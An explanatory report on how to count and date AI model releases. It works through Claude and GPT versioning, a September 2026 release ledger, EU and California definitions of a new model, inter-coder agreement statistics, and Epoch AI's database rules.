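# Measuring the release cadence of frontier models, open-weight checkpoints and agent platform updates

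## Models, versions and products: what there is to count

Release cadence is the rate at which developers make new or changed AI systems available to people outside their own organisations. Each release is a dated event, but the term can cover a laboratory's new flagship model, a hobbyist's upload of a compressed copy of somebody else's model, or a software firm's update that lets its assistant send e-mail as well as read it. Depending on which of these a count includes, the yearly total ranges from about a dozen to more than a million.

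Claude, the family of language models that the American company Anthropic develops, shows most of what can change in such a system.

### From a training run to something people can use

A language model's abilities lie almost entirely in its weights, the long list of numbers that training adjusts. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns regularities from huge amounts of data. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes further training, testing and tuning of the model's behaviour after that. Developers call this later training post-training, and it turns a system that only continues text into one that answers questions, uses tools and declines some requests.

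During training, the developer saves the model's weights, usually many times. Each saved set is a checkpoint. Most checkpoints never leave the company, and a count of releases can include only those that do.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud partner, and customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program calls another. Claude works this way, as do all eight models in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a tutorial site's list of that month's big launches. Open weights are weights the public can download, under whatever licence the developer attaches.

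The difference matters for counting because people make new models, called derivatives, from the ones they download. They may fine-tune a model (train it further on new data), attach an adapter (a small set of extra weights), merge the weights of several models, or convert the files to another format. They may also quantize a model, which means storing each number less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found 146 derivatives of one downloadable model, IBM's granite-3.1. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantizations. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tunes. Counting the derivatives along with IBM's original gives 147 models instead of one.

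Most people use a model through a product. Anthropic has a chat app, a programming tool called Claude Code, and Claude Cowork, which does office work. Claude Code and Cowork are agent platforms, which are products that let a model act through tools such as a browser or a file system. An agent platform consists of a model, the software around it and a set of permissions. One model can appear in several products at once. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic made Sonnet 5 available in the chat app, in Claude Code and through the API (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). This could count as one release or three, depending on the counting rule.

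### What can change, and under what name

A hosted system has at least eight layers that a developer can change more or less separately.

| Layer | What it is in Claude's case | New model name when it changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Everything that Anthropic sells as a Claude model | Yes |
| Generation | The whole number: Claude 4, Claude 5 | Yes |
| Point release | The decimal: Fable 5.1, then Fable 5.2 | Yes |
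| Size variant | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, roughly from small and cheap upwards | Yes |
| Snapshot | One fixed version with its own ID, such as `claude-opus-5-5` | Yes, though an alias can hide it |
| Reasoning effort | How much work the model puts into a response | No |
| System prompt | Standing instructions at the head of each conversation | No |
| Surrounding software | Safety filters, request routing, tools, permissions | No |

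Even where the name does change, it is a loose guide. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four current models: Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Fable has the lowest version number of the four, yet Anthropic recommends it for the hardest work. Haiku seems to have gone straight from 4.5 to 5.5, since no Haiku 5 appears in the company's release notes or model lists, so subtracting version numbers does not give the number of releases. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 together with Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the pair as the same underlying model, so a list of launches will count that model twice. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everybody, while only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos.

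A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a hosted model that customers can call by name, so they know exactly which version they are using. Before version 4.6, Anthropic put the date in the name, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Customers could also use an alias, a model name whose underlying snapshot the provider can change. The alias `claude-sonnet-4-5` points to the most recent dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. In a 2025 edition of its *Models overview*, Anthropic said it would typically move its aliases to a new snapshot within a week.

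Starting with version 4.6, Anthropic's model IDs no longer include dates, and each short name refers to one fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes it as a common misconception that `claude-sonnet-4-6` points to the newest version. The company promises never to change the weights or configuration behind such an ID. Similar-looking names therefore follow different rules, and a researcher who logs only the names has to know which rule applied when. Other developers still use aliases that move to new snapshots. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four occasions between 24 June and 24 November 2026 when the company pointed its `chat-latest` alias to a new snapshot. Outsiders can't easily look up the current one. In the forum thread *More detailed information about models*, a developer complained that OpenAI's machine-readable list of models does not show which snapshot an alias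 points to.

The lower rows of the table cover differences that a model's name does not show. Claude's effort setting has five levels, from low to max, and governs how many tokens (the chunks of text in which providers measure and bill usage) the model spends on a request. Changing the level affects speed, cost and quality, but the snapshot stays the same. Many customers never change the setting, so the default matters. Opus 5 runs at high effort by default and Opus 5.5 at medium, so, as Anthropic's *Effort* notes, a request with no effort setting runs one level lower on the newer model. Anyone who compares the two at their default settings is measuring the combined effect of new weights and lower effort. The default can also depend on the product. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* gives that model's default in Claude Code as extra high, one level above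 the API's.

System prompts can change while a model's version number stays the same. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a public archive of the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its chat apps, with a dated history for each. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, gives the example of Haiku 4.5, whose original prompt dates from 15 October 2025 and whose revised prompt dates from 18 January 2026. Anthropic also revised the prompt for Opus 4 twice. The archive has gaps because Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork. Willison thinks that important parts are missing even for the chat app, because when he asked Fable 5.1, its answer included rules for ending abusive conversations that do not appear in the published text. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but the answer suggested that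 the missing rules might be in blocks of text that the app adds depending on which features a user has switched on.

The last thing to count is the software around the model. Anthropic promises to keep a model's weights fixed, but not the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen them for danger, or the sampling logic that picks each next token from the model's probabilities. The company acknowledges that updates to these parts occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Some differences could be larger. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that when the safeguards on Fable 5.2 block a request, an earlier Opus model answers it. By Anthropic's figures, such blocks are about 55% rarer than they were with Fable 5.1. Making a classifier stricter or looser would therefore change which model answers some requests,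 even though the user would still see the same model name.

### Three streams and the people who record them

Releases reach the public in three streams: from frontier laboratories, through model hubs and as updates to agent platforms.

Frontier laboratories are the companies that build frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability or training compute for their time. Sources draw that line differently. *Data on AI Models* (2025), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles for research on long-run trends in AI, defines them as the models that were in the top ten by training compute when they came out. The laboratories also keep lists, for different purposes. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists the launch of Fable 5.2 directly below the start of the roadshow for the company's stock-market flotation.

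Model hubs are sites where anyone can upload and download model files. Hugging Face, the largest, organizes models into repositories, each consisting of one model page and its files. Laufer and colleagues report that the site stores each repository's creation date, downloads, likes, trending score and tags, which can name the parent of a derivative model. This information helps people find and load models. A laboratory's new base model and each quantized copy of it get separate entries.

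For agent platforms, the record is usually a page of product notes. According to an entry of 7 July 2026 in Anthropic's *Release notes*, for example, Claude's connection to Microsoft 365 could now send e-mail, manage calendars and create files if an administrator allowed it. Previously, it could only search and read. Claude gained these abilities without a change of model. The same page also lists model launches, memory features and new options for administrators. OpenAI's changelog is just as mixed, with entries on error codes and expiry dates for access keys around the launch of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026.

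A press office announces what it wants people to notice, while changelog editors record whatever might break a customer's program. Nobody designed either record to measure cadence. A count of releases from either one partly reflects these habits, so if the habits change, the count will change even when the pace of development stays the same.

### Who wants to know

Buyers have the most practical interest, because a firm that builds on a hosted model has to test the replacement before the old version is withdrawn. OpenAI's *Deprecations* exists to give customers time to do this. Faster turnover means more frequent testing. Forecasters want a series they can extend into the future, so an entry in 2023 and an entry in 2026 must represent the same kind of event.

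Regulators need definitions more than totals. Fraza reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay of 30 November 2026 that developers wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Such a rule has to define "new". Fable 5.2 would presumably count. It is less clear whether an old snapshot with a higher effort setting and better tools would, though it may be more useful for research than Fable 5.2.

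Investigators use release dates to judge whether a release could have led to a later event. On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the company Moonshot AI had built its open-weight model Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, that is, by training on its outputs. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports the reply of Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, which was too short a time to collect the data, train a model and release it. His argument depends on how long Fable 5 was available, which the launch date alone does not show. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Willison (2026) found this sequence in the system prompt of Opus 5. Customers therefore had access for about 24 of the 43 days between the launch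 and Kratsios's statement. This strengthens Hancock's point but does not rule out that Moonshot used an earlier Claude model.

Closeness in time can also suggest a link when the dates are very weak evidence of one. A long new passage against reproducing song lyrics appeared in the system prompt for Fable 5.1 within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. He is probably right, but most of the evidence for a link is the shared subject matter rather than the timing. TecAdmin lists launches on six separate days between 9 and 18 November 2026 (the developers' own pages confirm the dates for Anthropic and OpenAI), so anything else that happened in those ten days came no more than three days after a launch.

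### How often and how much

Cadence is how often releases come. Capability progress is how much better the systems get, and a count of releases does not measure it.

A count of releases gives each new model equal weight, whether or not it advances the frontier. Sonnet 5 came out about a month after Opus 4.8, and Anthropic described its performance as close to the older model's at a lower price. That gave buyers good reason to care, but it did not advance the frontier. Opus 5 followed on 24 July, and Anthropic said it came close to Fable 5 at half the price. Sometimes a single release shows a gain on one test but not on others. Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more software vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 and 10.2% more than Opus 5.5 on one of Anthropic's internal tests, but it was roughly level with Opus 5.5 on the company's other evaluations of that skill.

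A company's release count can also rise while it delays its next model. In the essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the availability of current models. The delay also does not stop Anthropic from shipping point releases, new prompts and new agent features, so its release count for that winter could rise during the delay.

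## Deciding what counts as one release and which date it gets

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI released 2, 10, 13 or 32 models in September 2026, depending on what counts as one release. The gaps between these figures are much larger than the errors a careful person would make in applying any one rule. The choice of date also affects the count, though less, because a model can reach its first outside users weeks before it reaches everybody else. Anyone who publishes a count therefore has to say what they counted and which date they used.

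### Rules for counting

The most inclusive rule counts every name that a customer can request as a separate release. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, an independent website, comes close to this, with separate entries for a model's ordinary version, its "Pro" version and the batch service for each, which handles requests in bulk but takes longer to answer. The rule suits people who maintain price lists, or software that chooses between models, because each name may need its own entry. For most other purposes, it overcounts by treating one model as several releases.

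A stricter rule counts each new set of weights that outsiders can use, whatever the developer calls it. Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities need this rule because new weights can behave in ways that nobody has tested. Anyone can check whether two downloadable models share weights by comparing their files. For hosted models, only the developer knows, so anyone counting releases has to assume that a new version number means new weights unless the developer says otherwise.

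Counting generations, meaning changes in the whole number of a version, gives a short list that is easy to check. It suits histories that span many years and cover only the biggest launches. But companies choose their own version numbers, probably for marketing reasons as much as technical ones. A count of generations leaves out all six models released as Google went from Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.7 and then 3.8 between 21 July and 2 September 2026, and Meta went from Muse Spark 1.1 to 1.3 between 16 July and 2 September.

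Buyers care more about general availability. A model can be defined as generally available once any customer in the developer's main market can start using it without individual approval. This definition excludes restricted models such as Claude Mythos. It is also the best rule for estimating how many people a model could have affected by a given date.

Regulators and forecasters often want only the models above some threshold of training compute or capability. Developers of hosted models seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to rely on estimates, and the estimators have selection rules too (Epoch AI, for instance, prefers whichever of several related models used the most compute). Capability is easier to observe, but the result depends on the test. A rule might admit any model at least as strong as its developer's best existing one. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI launched on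 29 September 2026, would meet that rule on one test and fail it on two others. Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026) reports OpenAI's own comparisons of the model with GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest public model. The two scored the same on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of hard programming tasks in real code. GPT-6.1 Sol was 2.1 points behind on OSWorld 2.0, which covers long stretches of work on a computer, and Astra had the top score, 68.1%, on a test of scientific research.

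Another useful rule for questions about timing is to count everything one developer releases on one day as a single launch. If a company releases three models in one announcement, an unrelated event has only one chance to fall near that announcement, so counting three launches would exaggerate how crowded the calendar is.

### September 2026, entry by entry

The ledger below covers the five companies for one month. Most dates come from LM Market Cap, but GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have the dates their developers launched them. LM Market Cap does not list Mythos 5.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, so each has the date of the model released alongside it.

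| First outside access | Developer | Name | New weights? | New generation? | Open to ordinary customers by 30 September? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | No, same as Fable 5.1 | No | No |
| 2 September | Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | No | Yes |
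| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes, in stages |
| 21 September | xAI | Grok 4.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | Yes | No, Astra came first | Yes |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | Yes | No, Astra came first | Yes |
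| 28 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | No | Yes |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Yes | Yes | No |

Applying the rules to these rows gives the following totals.

| Rule | Releases in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Every entry in the tracker for these five companies | 32 |
| Every model name | 13 |
| Every distinct set of weights | 11 or 12 |
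| Every launch (one developer, one day) | 10 |
| Every generally available model | 10 or 11 |
| Every new generation | 2 |
| Every new generation that was generally available | 1 |
| Every model above a compute threshold | Unknown without the developers' figures |

Both ranges come from uncertainty about Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. It has its own weights if Google trained it further for security work, but not if Google only loosened the filters on 3.8 Flash. A count should keep the range until there is evidence either way, because a guess entered in a spreadsheet is soon mistaken for a fact.

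GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are easy to leave out, and without them the count of names falls to 11. Qazinform's *OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) confirms the launch on 22 September. GPT-6.1 Sol followed seven days later, and the price cards in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* list only GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A count of September's releases based on a list of current models would therefore miss GPT-6 Sol. This method is most likely to miss models that a developer replaces quickly, so the error is largest when releases are most frequent.

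The tracker's total of 32 is high for a different reason. Thirteen of its entries are batch services, four are Pro versions, and one is a "Contributor" edition of Muse Spark 1.3. Another four are aliases dated 11 September, called GPT Astra Latest, GPT Sol Latest, GPT Terra Latest and GPT Luna Latest. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out eleven days later, and the next Terra model came out on 26 October, so on 11 September the Sol, Terra and Luna aliases must have pointed to models that OpenAI had opened to the public in July. Removing these 22 entries leaves ten. Other trackers count differently. LLMReference's *The LLM market, this week* lists 147 launches in about thirty days ending in early November, while LM Market Cap lists 37 for roughly the same period.

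Even counting names requires deciding what qualifies as one. On 29 September OpenAI also began selling GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast. According to Mynavi News, this is a service tier that runs up to eight times as fast in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and up to six times as fast through the API. The ledger excludes it because the model is the same. Someone studying what programmers can build might include it, for a total of 14 names, because a large gain in speed makes some products practical for the first time.

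### Choosing a date

A release can have up to five dates, and developers do not always go through the stages in the same order.

The announcement date is the day the developer makes the model public knowledge. A preview is a version the developer labels as unfinished. Restricted access means only chosen outsiders can use the model. The publication date for weights is the first day the public can download a complete set of the model's files.

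Preview status and restricted access often go together, but "preview" is the developer's own label, while restricted access describes who can use the model. GPT-5.6 had both. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, starting on 26 June 2026, and promised general availability later. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gives 9 July as the day of public access. Because a quarter ended during those 13 days, one analyst could count all three models in the second quarter of 2026 and another in the third, each with a primary source.

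DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had an open preview before its general release. The tracker lists version 0423 on 24 April 2026 and tags it as open source, so people outside the company could apparently use and modify it from the spring. The general release came on 13 August, 111 days after the April listing. Dating V4 Pro to August would ignore almost four months of use. The August files have their own version label, 0813, which suggests new weights. V4 Pro is best counted as two releases under the weights rule and as one release with a long preview under the general availability rule.

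The same model shows why a date can be off by a day. The tracker lists version 0813 under 12 August, a day earlier than the date in the model's name, probably because 13 August begins in China while it is still 12 August in the United States. A simple convention is to use the date at the developer's headquarters and not to base any argument on a one-day difference.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September for a limited set of organisations, with ordinary subscribers to follow over the next days. The tracker lists it under 4 September. Access also depended on the product. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Sol/Luna」発表 料金半額、ただし普通のChatではまだ使えず*, people on the Plus plan could use Astra in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks, but not in ordinary chat. Sol and Luna started the same way on 22 September. According to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Release Date, Models, and Pricing* (2026),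 a cloud vendor's blog post, GPT-6 reached everyone in ChatGPT on 7 October, as Sol on paid plans and Luna on the free and Go plans. If that is right, the GPT-6 generation reached the product most people know 34 days after its first release. A study of programmers should use the September dates, but a study of how the public writes or learns should probably use 7 October.

For open models, the date the weights became available can be the hardest to establish. Mistral AI launched Mistral Large 4 as a preview on 6 October 2026, according to LM Market Cap, which also tags the model as open source. The tag is undated, so it doesn't show whether people could download the weights that day or only later. The first upload of a full set of weight files to Mistral's own repository would be good evidence. The repository's creation date is not enough, because a company can set up the page privately and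 add the files on another day. The weights date should be left blank until somebody has checked the upload.

A developer can also publish weights so late that they look like a new model. The tracker lists Muse Spark Open on 15 October, three months after Muse Spark 1.1. The name alone does not show whether Meta published the weights of a version it was already hosting, which would make this a late stage of an old release, or trained the open version separately, which would make it a new one.

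A sensible default is the first day on which outsiders could use the model, not counting people the developer engaged to test it. This fits the definition of a release better than the announcement date, because announcements can precede access by weeks. The other dates still belong in the record because some questions depend on them. News coverage follows the announcement, while a buyer's deadline depends on general availability. The public cannot fine-tune a model until its weights are out. For the dispute over whether Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs, the important date is first access to Claude, restricted or not, because a single approved customer could have started collecting data then.

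### Suspended, shelved and internal models

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch and restored it on 1 July 2026. Axios wrote a week later that Anthropic had "(re-)launched" it. This should count as one release, dated 9 June, with a note of the interruption. Counting the return separately would make Anthropic's cadence look faster because of a US export decision. If Anthropic had brought the model back with new weights, it would be a second release under the weights rule, but changed safeguards alone would not make it one.

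GPT-6.1 Astra does not count as a release because it never came out. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost*, which relays a report by France 24, says that OpenAI dropped its plans for the model because it often ignored instructions. OpenAI announced this on 28 September, one day before it launched GPT-6.1 Sol. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, describes Sol as the first model of the 6.1 series to reach the public and says that Astra, the flagship, is going back for more work. The two reports leave different impressions of whether Astra might still appear, but this does not affect the count. If OpenAI ships it later, its release date will be the day it ships.

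Gaps like these are another reason not to infer releases from version numbers. The tracker has no GPT-6 Terra, and Yotta Labs describes GPT-6 as a family of three models: Astra, Sol and Luna. But someone who saw GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra on sale could easily assume that a GPT-6 Terra had come before, and that a GPT-6.1 Astra existed too.

Shelved models should still be listed separately. If a laboratory finishes four models and releases three, the release count reflects its caution as well as its speed, and an outsider who sees only the releases can't separate the two. The list will always be incomplete because companies choose which shelved models to disclose.

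Models that a laboratory uses only internally raise a similar problem. They may write code, generate training data or help build the next model for months before any customer sees them. They are not releases, but a long internal period makes release dates lag behind the technology. Two companies could develop models at the same pace and have quite different release calendars because one keeps its models back for longer. European guidance takes a wider view of internal use.

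### What the law treats as a new model

Legislators had to solve the same problem, because a duty that applies to each new model requires a test for what counts as new. The European Union and California chose different tests.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the Act to mean that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run. Any later changes by the same provider belong to that lifecycle and do not create a new model. The Commission reasons that developers distil, quantize and merge their models so often that nobody could say where one model ends and the next begins. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, takes the guidelines to mean that an original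 developer's later changes never amount to a new model.

The rule is different when somebody else changes the model. The outsider becomes the provider of a modified model if the change is significant, and the Commission's indicator of significance is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations counted to measure training compute), the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the outsider neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

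In this example, the fixed threshold is one-sixth of the true one. A company that did not know the original model's training compute could therefore become a provider through a modification that would not have counted if it had known. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same extra training takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small models.

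Few modifications come close to a third. The European Commission concedes this and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says outsiders become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Quantizing a model takes little or no training, and an ordinary fine-tune takes far less than pretraining. The 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite model would almost certainly add nothing to a count under this test.

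Under the guidelines, the same further training can be classified differently depending only on who does it. If the original developer trains a model further, using half as much compute as the original training took, it stays the same model, but if another company does this, that company becomes the provider of a modified model. This makes sense for assigning responsibility, which is the purpose of the guidelines, but it is a poor measure of how often technology changes. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

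The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The Act has no number or test for "substantially". The original developer's own changes can trigger this duty, which is the reverse of the Commission's approach.

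The two tests could lead to different answers for GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI calls an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol. If OpenAI built it from the same pretraining run, the European guidelines treat the two as one model. In California, the answer would depend on whether the upgrade was substantial. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.1 Sol more than doubled its predecessor's score on the test of scientific research and cut the share of answers with a factual error from 11.4% to 7.7% on a test at low effort. Those improvements sound substantial, but a lawyer could argue otherwise, and the Act applies only if the model used enough compute.

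Outsiders could hardly apply the European test to the September ledger, because it requires the number of separate pretraining runs, which developers of hosted models rarely disclose. Qazinform reports that OpenAI developed Sol and Luna with methods similar to those behind Astra, but that could mean separate runs or one shared run. In principle, the count for the month could be anywhere from 0 to 12.

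The two laws also differ on when a model counts as released. The Commission uses the date when a provider first makes the model available on the EU market, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot or an app. A model that launches first in the United States will therefore have a later European date. The Commission's examples also include a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the Union. In California, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, and access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. A laboratory that used a model only internally to run a service for customers could therefore have placed it on the EU market without deploying it in California.

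The transparency reports required by the Californian law may be its most useful part for people who count releases. ZwillGen, another law firm, lists the release date among the items each report must include. From 1 January 2026, when the Act took effect, each covered model should have a dated document from its developer. The reports will not cover smaller models, and a developer may publish nothing for a point release if it decides that the release is not a substantial change. They are still better evidence than a news story or a tracker entry.

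### A coding sheet for two people

The sheet below turns the choices above into steps so that different people apply them in the same way. A coder fills in one sheet for each candidate name.

1. **Name.** Write the developer, the exact name and any version label or API name.
2. **Outside use.** Has anyone outside the developer, other than people engaged to test it, been able to use it? If not, put it on the list of unreleased models and stop.
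3. **Kind of entry.** Mark it as a model, an alias, a batch service, a speed tier or another way to buy an existing model. Only models go further.
4. **Weights.** Does it share weights with an earlier or simultaneous release? Answer yes, no or unclear, and note the evidence. A new version number counts as a no unless the developer says otherwise.
5. **Generation.** Is this the first model with its whole number from this developer?
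6. **Dates.** Enter the announcement, first outside access, general availability and publication of weights, using the date at the developer's headquarters. Mark whether the developer called the first version a preview. Leave a date empty if no source supports it.
7. **Interruptions.** Enter the dates of any suspension, return or withdrawal.
8. **Source.** Name the source for each date, the developer's own page if possible, and the day on which the coder read it.

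Sorting the completed sheets then gives the totals under most of the rules, so nobody has to choose one rule in advance. A rule that uses a threshold needs one more column, for compute or test scores.

To test the sheet, two people should fill it in independently for the same month. September 2026 is no longer suitable because the ledger above shows the answers, but it can illustrate the arithmetic. The tracker's 32 entries, plus Mythos 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, make 36 candidates. Suppose each person accepts 13 of them as models, but only 11 are the same. Then they both reject 21 and disagree on four, so they agree on 32 of 36 candidates, or 89%.

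That figure is flattering, because two people who accepted 13 candidates at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two coders, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance that both accept a candidate is 13/36 × 13/36, and the chance that both reject it is 23/36 × 23/36. These add up to 0.54, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.76. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers who code texts ask for about 0.8, so this pair would need to make the sheet more precise.

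Kappa also depends on how many easy cases are on the list. Thirteen of the 36 candidates are batch services with the word "batch" in their names, and no coder who has read step 3 will accept one. Without them, the coders agree on 19 of 23, and kappa drops to about 0.65 even though their decisions haven't changed. A published kappa should come with the list of candidates, or at least a description of how the coders drew it up.

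The agreement statistic can't reveal a model that both coders missed. If both started from the price cards on OpenAI's page for GPT-6.1 Sol, they would both miss GPT-6 Sol and still agree perfectly. The coders should therefore search for candidates independently before merging their lists, and report how many models only one of them found.

Dates need a different measure, because a one-day disagreement is much less serious than a one-month disagreement. The simplest approach is to report, for each kind of date, the share that match exactly, the share that match within one day, and the size of the largest gaps. If the tracker were the second coder for OpenAI's four September models, it would match the launch dates for three and miss Astra's by one day. For Gemini 4 Argon, it lists 13 October, 13 days after Google's announcement. A one-day gap probably comes from a time zone or a late listing,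 while a 13-day gap more likely means that the two coders dated different stages, which a clearer definition in step 6 would fix.

After calculating agreement, the coders can discuss their differences and settle on a final version, with a third person deciding any cases they can't resolve. If the discussion changes a rule, they have to apply the new rule to every month they have already coded. They should publish the agreement figure from before the discussion, because the two sets of answers are no longer independent afterwards.

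## What Epoch AI's model records count and show

Filling in a sheet for every candidate name is practical only for a month or two of releases, so most people studying a longer period start from existing records. Epoch AI maintains what it calls the largest public database of machine learning models, which held 3,731 models by late November 2026. Epoch began collecting the data to study trends in training compute, and several of its rules make the database a poor record of how often models come out. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, takes its yearly totals of "notable" models from this database, and those totals seem to show releases falling since 2023.

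### How a model gets in

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists three criteria for including a model in its records. Reliable documents must show that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, it must learn rather than follow fixed rules, and someone must have trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own. A theoretical study of the same kind of system doesn't qualify because there was no trained model.

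None of the tests concerns access, so the database includes models that the public could never use. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), sorts Epoch's 61 notable models of 2024 by access. Ten were "unreleased", meaning that only the developer or select partners could use them, and two had unclear access. The other 49 were certainly releases, and any of the ten that reached an outside partner also count as releases.

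Once a model is in the database, Epoch marks it as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training compute cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark
- an equivalent level of historical significance
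- in the judgement of Epoch's staff, at least as much importance as the other criteria require

The cost criterion gets harder to meet as the largest models get more expensive. Malik's *70 Years of AI*, a student's analysis of the database, puts the highest training cost at $388 million, which would make the threshold about $3.9 million. A model that cost $2 million now has to qualify some other way, though its cost alone would once have been enough.

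The last criterion is explicitly discretionary, but staff also use judgement in applying some of the others. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Where no benchmark exists, staff can accept other evidence, as they did for GraphCast, a weather model whose developers compared it with others on a weather database. These rules are sensible for picking out important models, but two careful people could disagree about which models qualify. A model does not qualify under any of the rules just because it is new.

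Epoch runs an automated Google search each week to find candidate models, and staff add others by hand from news coverage, lab announcements, benchmark tables and literature reviews. Major models should appear within two weeks, and the most prominent within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and weaker for fields such as audio generation, so a burst of new speech models could go largely unrecorded.

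Epoch prefers to record whichever related model used the most compute, which hides release cadence. The rule covers different sizes of a model and multiple checkpoints from one training run, although Epoch may add other versions that are notable in their own right. If the rule were applied strictly to the ledger for September 2026, it could keep GPT-6 Astra and drop GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out 19 days later, so two launches would be counted as one. If a developer released the small versions first and the large one months afterwards, the remaining entry would also have the later date.

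Epoch evidently does not apply the rule strictly, since the AI Index counts 19 notable OpenAI models in 2025, almost certainly including close relatives. For counting, this is worse than a strict rule, which would omit close relatives in every model family. Epoch instead omits more of them in some families than in others, and nobody outside Epoch can easily tell which families those are.

### What the date column contains

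Epoch AI's *Records* describes each field in the database. All but 13 of the 3,731 models have a date, which can be the date of publication, announcement or release. One column therefore combines stages that the coding sheet records separately. For GPT-5.6, either the preview date or the date of public access 13 days later would be a valid entry.

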